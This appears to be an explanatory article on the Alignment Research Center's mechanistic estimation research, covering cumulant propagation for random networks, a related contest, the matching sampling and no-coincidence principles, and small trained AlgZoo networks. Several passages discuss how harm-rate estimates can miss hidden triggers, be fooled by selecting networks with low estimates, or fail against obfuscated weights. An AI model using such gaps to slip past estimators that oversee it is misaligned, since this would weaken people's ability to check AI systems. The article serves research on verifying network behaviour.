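Someone who presumes independence inside one network usually can't measure the resulting error, because that would require knowing the true frequency. But one can sometimes prove how large the error is on average over a class of networks. Wu and colleagues did this for MLPs with random weights. Their estimators use cumulant propagation, which computes means, covariances and higher cumulants layer by layer without running the network on any inputs.

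### A fixed-network average, scored by a class average

The estimator receives the weights θ of one network and has to find that network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs. This target is a fixed-network average. To score the estimator, Wu and colleagues take a class average of its squared error:

average over θ of (G(θ) − E_x[M_θ(x)])².

Here G(θ) is the estimate, and the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the network's width.

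An estimator can't do well using only information about the class of networks. The final weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average output over the whole class is exactly zero. Any one network's average output differs from zero, and the estimator has to estimate it from that network's weights.

For a network of fixed depth, one run takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε².

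### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two results for networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial functions φ. The basic form of cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², so it matches sampling as the width grows. A factorized version stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form and takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster. The second result requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

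Tracking covariances means multiplying a covariance matrix by the weights, which takes about n³ operations per layer, and the final mean squared error is about 1/n². To match this, sampling would need n² runs of n² operations each, or n⁴ in total. At a width of 1,000, sampling would take about 10¹² operations and tracking covariances about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. Tracking third-order cumulants reduces the error to about 1/n³ and, in compressed form, still takes only about n³ operations. However, the constant factor is larger, and with four hidden layers it takes about 23 times as many operations as tracking covariances.

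The theorems don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proofs can be extended to it. The theorems also require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so they apply to ever wider networks and don't guarantee that the estimate for a network of fixed width approaches the true value as computing time increases. Wu and colleagues list networks of fixed width and very deep networks as open problems.

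### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five random seeds for each setting. Their reference values came from 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms outperformed sampling about a thousandfold for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

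Each layer adds to the estimator's error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Their measurements roughly fit this formula for deep networks. Under the formula, going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies the error by 64 for K = 3 and by 256 for K = 4. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

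The results also depend on careful treatment of cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, such as variances. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. With two hidden layers, the algorithms still beat sampling when measured by running time, but their advantage was generally smaller, largely because of inefficient code.

### Deeper networks and a contest

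In May 2026, the Center and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants write a program that estimates the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights, using a limited number of operations. The contest allows any method, but Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely.

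The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and the leading entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with learned corrections. Phase 1 increased the depth to 32, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, the organisers therefore made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. Both phases limited operations to the equivalent of about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Submissions closed on 17 October, with winners due on 15 November.

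*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a Phase 1 entry, ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen so that averaging over them gives the exact answer for polynomials up to degree 5. On 50 public networks, its score, which combines error and compute used, was 4.2 times better than a reference sampling method's. The entry uses no random draws, but it is closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation because it uses the weights only to run the network.

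A Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), adds three quarters of a covariance-propagation estimate to one quarter of a sampling estimate. If the two errors are unrelated and sampling has three times the mean squared error, these weights are the best, and the blend's mean squared error is a quarter below that of covariance propagation alone. The entry reports a reduction of 24.85 percent from its baseline on 100 public networks.

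For the final ranking, AIcrowd planned to run each team's chosen entry on new random networks. The accuracy prizes therefore also depend on an average over random networks.

### Rare outputs of random networks

Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to estimate low probabilities. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is an input frequency. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as many operations as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network.

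For frequencies around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times below 1/5,695, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent of the frequency. The typical error of sampling with 5,695 runs would be ten times the frequency. About 99 percent of such samples would contain no event and give an estimate of zero, and the rest would give an estimate at least a hundred times too high. The algorithm beat every alternative tested down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

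One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input by sampling and assumed a Gaussian shape. Another also sampled the third cumulant and was more accurate. Cumulant propagation, which calculates all three from the weights, was more accurate still. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of sampling them made little difference to the Gaussian method, so most of its error came from leaving out the higher cumulants.

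### A good average and one chosen network

If an estimator has a mean squared error of ε² over a class of networks, Markov's inequality implies that its error exceeds 10ε on at most 1 percent of them. This guarantee is useful for a network drawn at random from the class, but a network chosen in any other way may be among the 1 percent.

The guarantee for sampling, by contrast, covers every network. Each new run also has a different error, so an investigator can see how much the estimates vary. Cumulant propagation returns the same number every time for the same weights, so repeating the calculation gives no information about its error on that network.

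An estimator with a small average error can also make large errors on a few networks. Getting the harm rate wrong by 0.5 for one network in a billion adds only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the mean squared error. A few dozen test runs would reveal an error that large, but not that a network with an estimated harm rate of 10⁻⁹ has a true rate of 10⁻⁵. The rare-event test doesn't rule out such cases in trained networks either, because nobody had chosen the weights in that test to contain a hidden trigger or a repeated calculation.

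Using the estimate to choose a network makes errors more likely. Suppose a developer draws a million random networks that all have the same true harm rate and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, that estimate will be too low by nearly five times the typical error.

### Training against an estimate

Gradient descent can search for low estimates much more efficiently than random draws can. Wu and colleagues tried training against estimates from cumulant propagation in what they call mechanistic distillation. A student network of width 8 learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, the loss is

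E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

To calculate the covariance, the estimator has to treat the two networks as one large network in which both halves receive the same input. The outputs had an average variance of about 0.23, so if the estimator presumed that A and B were independent, it would estimate a perfect student's loss as about 0.46 instead of zero.

The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, which used 36 random inputs per step and a comparable number of operations. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The accuracy guarantees cover random weights, and a partly trained student's weights are no longer random. The estimated loss also has a systematic error that doesn't average out, whereas the errors from random inputs are unrelated from one step to the next and partly cancel. Averaging over the 256 training steps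 would reduce these unrelated errors to about a sixteenth of their size.

### The matching sampling principle

Wu and colleagues needed only the weights to match sampling on random networks. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that mechanistic estimators can do so for every network, provided they also receive an explanation of its structure. It published this conjecture in 2025 as the matching sampling principle. The first version states that every network design has an estimator G, and that every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

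- G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- The squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic, so it doesn't extrapolate from test runs.

The explanation is a file for G to read, and people might find it as incomprehensible as the network itself.

This version is too easy to satisfy. If the network's average output is 0.0317, the explanation can simply contain the number 0.0317, which G then returns. To prevent this, the Center gives the network two inputs, a context c and the usual random input x. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws c at random, and G must then estimate the average over x for that context:

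average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)].

With 100-bit contexts, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, far too many to list in a file roughly the size of the network. A useful explanation therefore has to describe structure that affects many of the averages. G only needs to be accurate on average over contexts, because a context could be any computer program, and an explanation written in advance can't describe the structure of every program.

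The random MLPs are a special case in which the weights are the context and no explanation is needed. The Center has also solved another case, estimating how often a random direction x has a non-negative dot product with all of k random vectors. This is also how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. Presuming that the k conditions are independent gives 2⁻ᵏ. The Center's method goes through the vectors one at a time, keeping a polynomial approximation of the function that is 1 when x passes every condition so far and 0 otherwise. Polynomials of degree 0 give 2⁻ᵏ again, while higher degrees keep some information about how the conditions overlap.

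An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the Center also states a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. E is meant to follow the training and add to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

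In this version, G has to be accurate on average over seeds as well as contexts. The guarantee is therefore still an average over a class, namely the networks that the training procedure could have produced. Any later selection among trained networks has to count as part of T.

Surprisingly, as Wu and colleagues note, the principle would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. We would reason instead from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

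### Why a large miss should have a reason

The matching sampling principle relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle: if a calculation has a property that is extremely unlikely according to a heuristic argument, there must be a structural reason for it. So if an estimator is accurate for most random networks but off by many standard deviations for one particular network, it should be missing some structure in that network. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same name, and Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that most practising mathematicians and physicists believe some form of the principle.

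In 2025, Eric Neyman stated a precise version for reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should map about a thousand of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The heuristic chance that it maps none of them to such outputs is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that only flips the last bit has the property, because any input ending in 0 gives an output ending in 1. Neyman conjectured that a fast program, given suitable advice, could confirm such a reason for every circuit with the property. He also conjectured that for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no advice would make the program accept.

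Small misses, such as the ten-bit circuit's 49 percent instead of 50, can happen by chance and don't need a reason.

Winer points out that any unusual property of a network lets us describe it more briefly. If one network in 2ᵏ has the property, we can identify a particular one by stating the property and the network's position in a list of all networks that have it, which saves about k bits. For example, at most one network in a thousand can have a squared error more than a thousand times the average, so any such network has a description about ten bits shorter than usual. This doesn't help an estimator, because decoding the description would require going through all possible networks and finding the true error for each.

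The Center therefore looks for short descriptions that a program can quickly expand into the full network. One approach would start with an estimator that works for every network that has no such description. For any other network, the short description would serve as the explanation, and the estimator would use it. The Center hopes that any structure that could make an estimator inaccurate also allows a short description that expands quickly. If so, it could be possible to go from estimates that are accurate on average over random networks to estimates that are accurate for each particular network.

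Christiano supports the no-coincidence principle by arguing that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment. This is weaker evidence about trained networks, because gradient descent finds behaviour far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained by hand. The general principle is also hard to refute, since someone may yet find the reason for any unexplained case, whereas a precise conjecture like Neyman's could be shown to be false.

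### Networks chosen from many candidates

A network can also be unusual only because someone searched for it. Suppose a training algorithm draws a trillion sets of weights whose average outputs vary like random noise, and keeps the one with the highest. Its average output will be about seven standard deviations above the mean, although nothing in the network's structure accounts for it.

The Center replies that E can observe the search and record in the explanation that the network was the highest of a trillion, so G can raise its estimate accordingly. G has to rely on the explanation because it has no short way to verify this from the finished network. The Center accepts this because the "train and explain" version already requires E's explanations to lead to accurate estimates on average. If explanations had to be verifiable, the Center would multiply G's allowed time by the size of θ,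 which it doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

ARC gives the same reply about obfuscated weights, since E could record the structure during training. That doesn't help a regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights, or a developer who never ran such an algorithm.

### Inputs from the world

The matching sampling principle assumes that inputs are random bits, but a chatbot's prompts come from people. The Center suggests adding a generative model that turns random bits into realistic inputs. For example, to study a network that classifies pictures of animals, one would treat the picture generator and the classifier as a single network with random input.

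The estimated frequency then applies only to pictures that the generator can produce. The explanation also has to cover the structure of the generator, which could be larger and more complicated than the classifier.

Simple summaries of real data can be enough to train small networks. Wu and colleagues mention that Fischer and colleagues (2022) trained small models by propagating means and covariances measured separately for each class of input, on datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

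### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

By 2025, the Center had partial results for a network with a very wide hidden layer of random weights and a trained output layer. The Center writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials and puts the coefficients in the explanation. The coefficients fit if the hidden layer has more units than the number of test runs that G has to match. The average output is an infinite sum of terms built from these coefficients. The Center could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was far wider than the input, but hadn't found a fast enough method for more moderate widths.

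The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The Center has studied three of them closely. Each takes a sequence of standard Gaussian numbers, one at a time, and is trained to output the position of the second largest, so its accuracy is an input frequency.

| Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
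| 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | almost exact |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

For two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are constant within each of six regions of the plane, bounded by rays from the origin. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, they would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore makes mistakes in two thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁, which together cover about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all directions, or one in 13,000. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be this accurate.

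The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking each one quickly becomes impractical. For the 32-weight network, the Center reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-weight network, it worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units compute. One, for example, tracks the largest positive number seen before the most recent one. By extending the same idea, the Center hand-built a larger network that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have too many strong connections to analyse this way, and the approximation errors add up. The Center therefore cannot calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

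A program that always returns 95.3 percent would be right for this network without analysing it. To rule out such accidental successes, the Center judges an estimator by its average error over networks trained from different seeds, or over copies of one network with random noise added to the weights. The second test takes less compute, but all its networks come from one training run, so an estimator could pass it and still fail on a network trained from another seed.

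A reader commenting on Christiano's post reported an exact account of the 432-weight network, based on a private repository. The account gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which matches a figure from sampling to six decimal places. Two separate calculations would be unlikely to agree so closely unless the sample contained tens of billions of runs. The account may therefore classify the mistakes found in a sample instead of predicting their number from the weights.

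### Christiano's odds

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks its plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, and extending the methods to networks trained on real-world data. In a reply to a comment, he writes that ARC can't yet understand even the simplest networks as well as it wants to, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out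 within 6 to 12 months.
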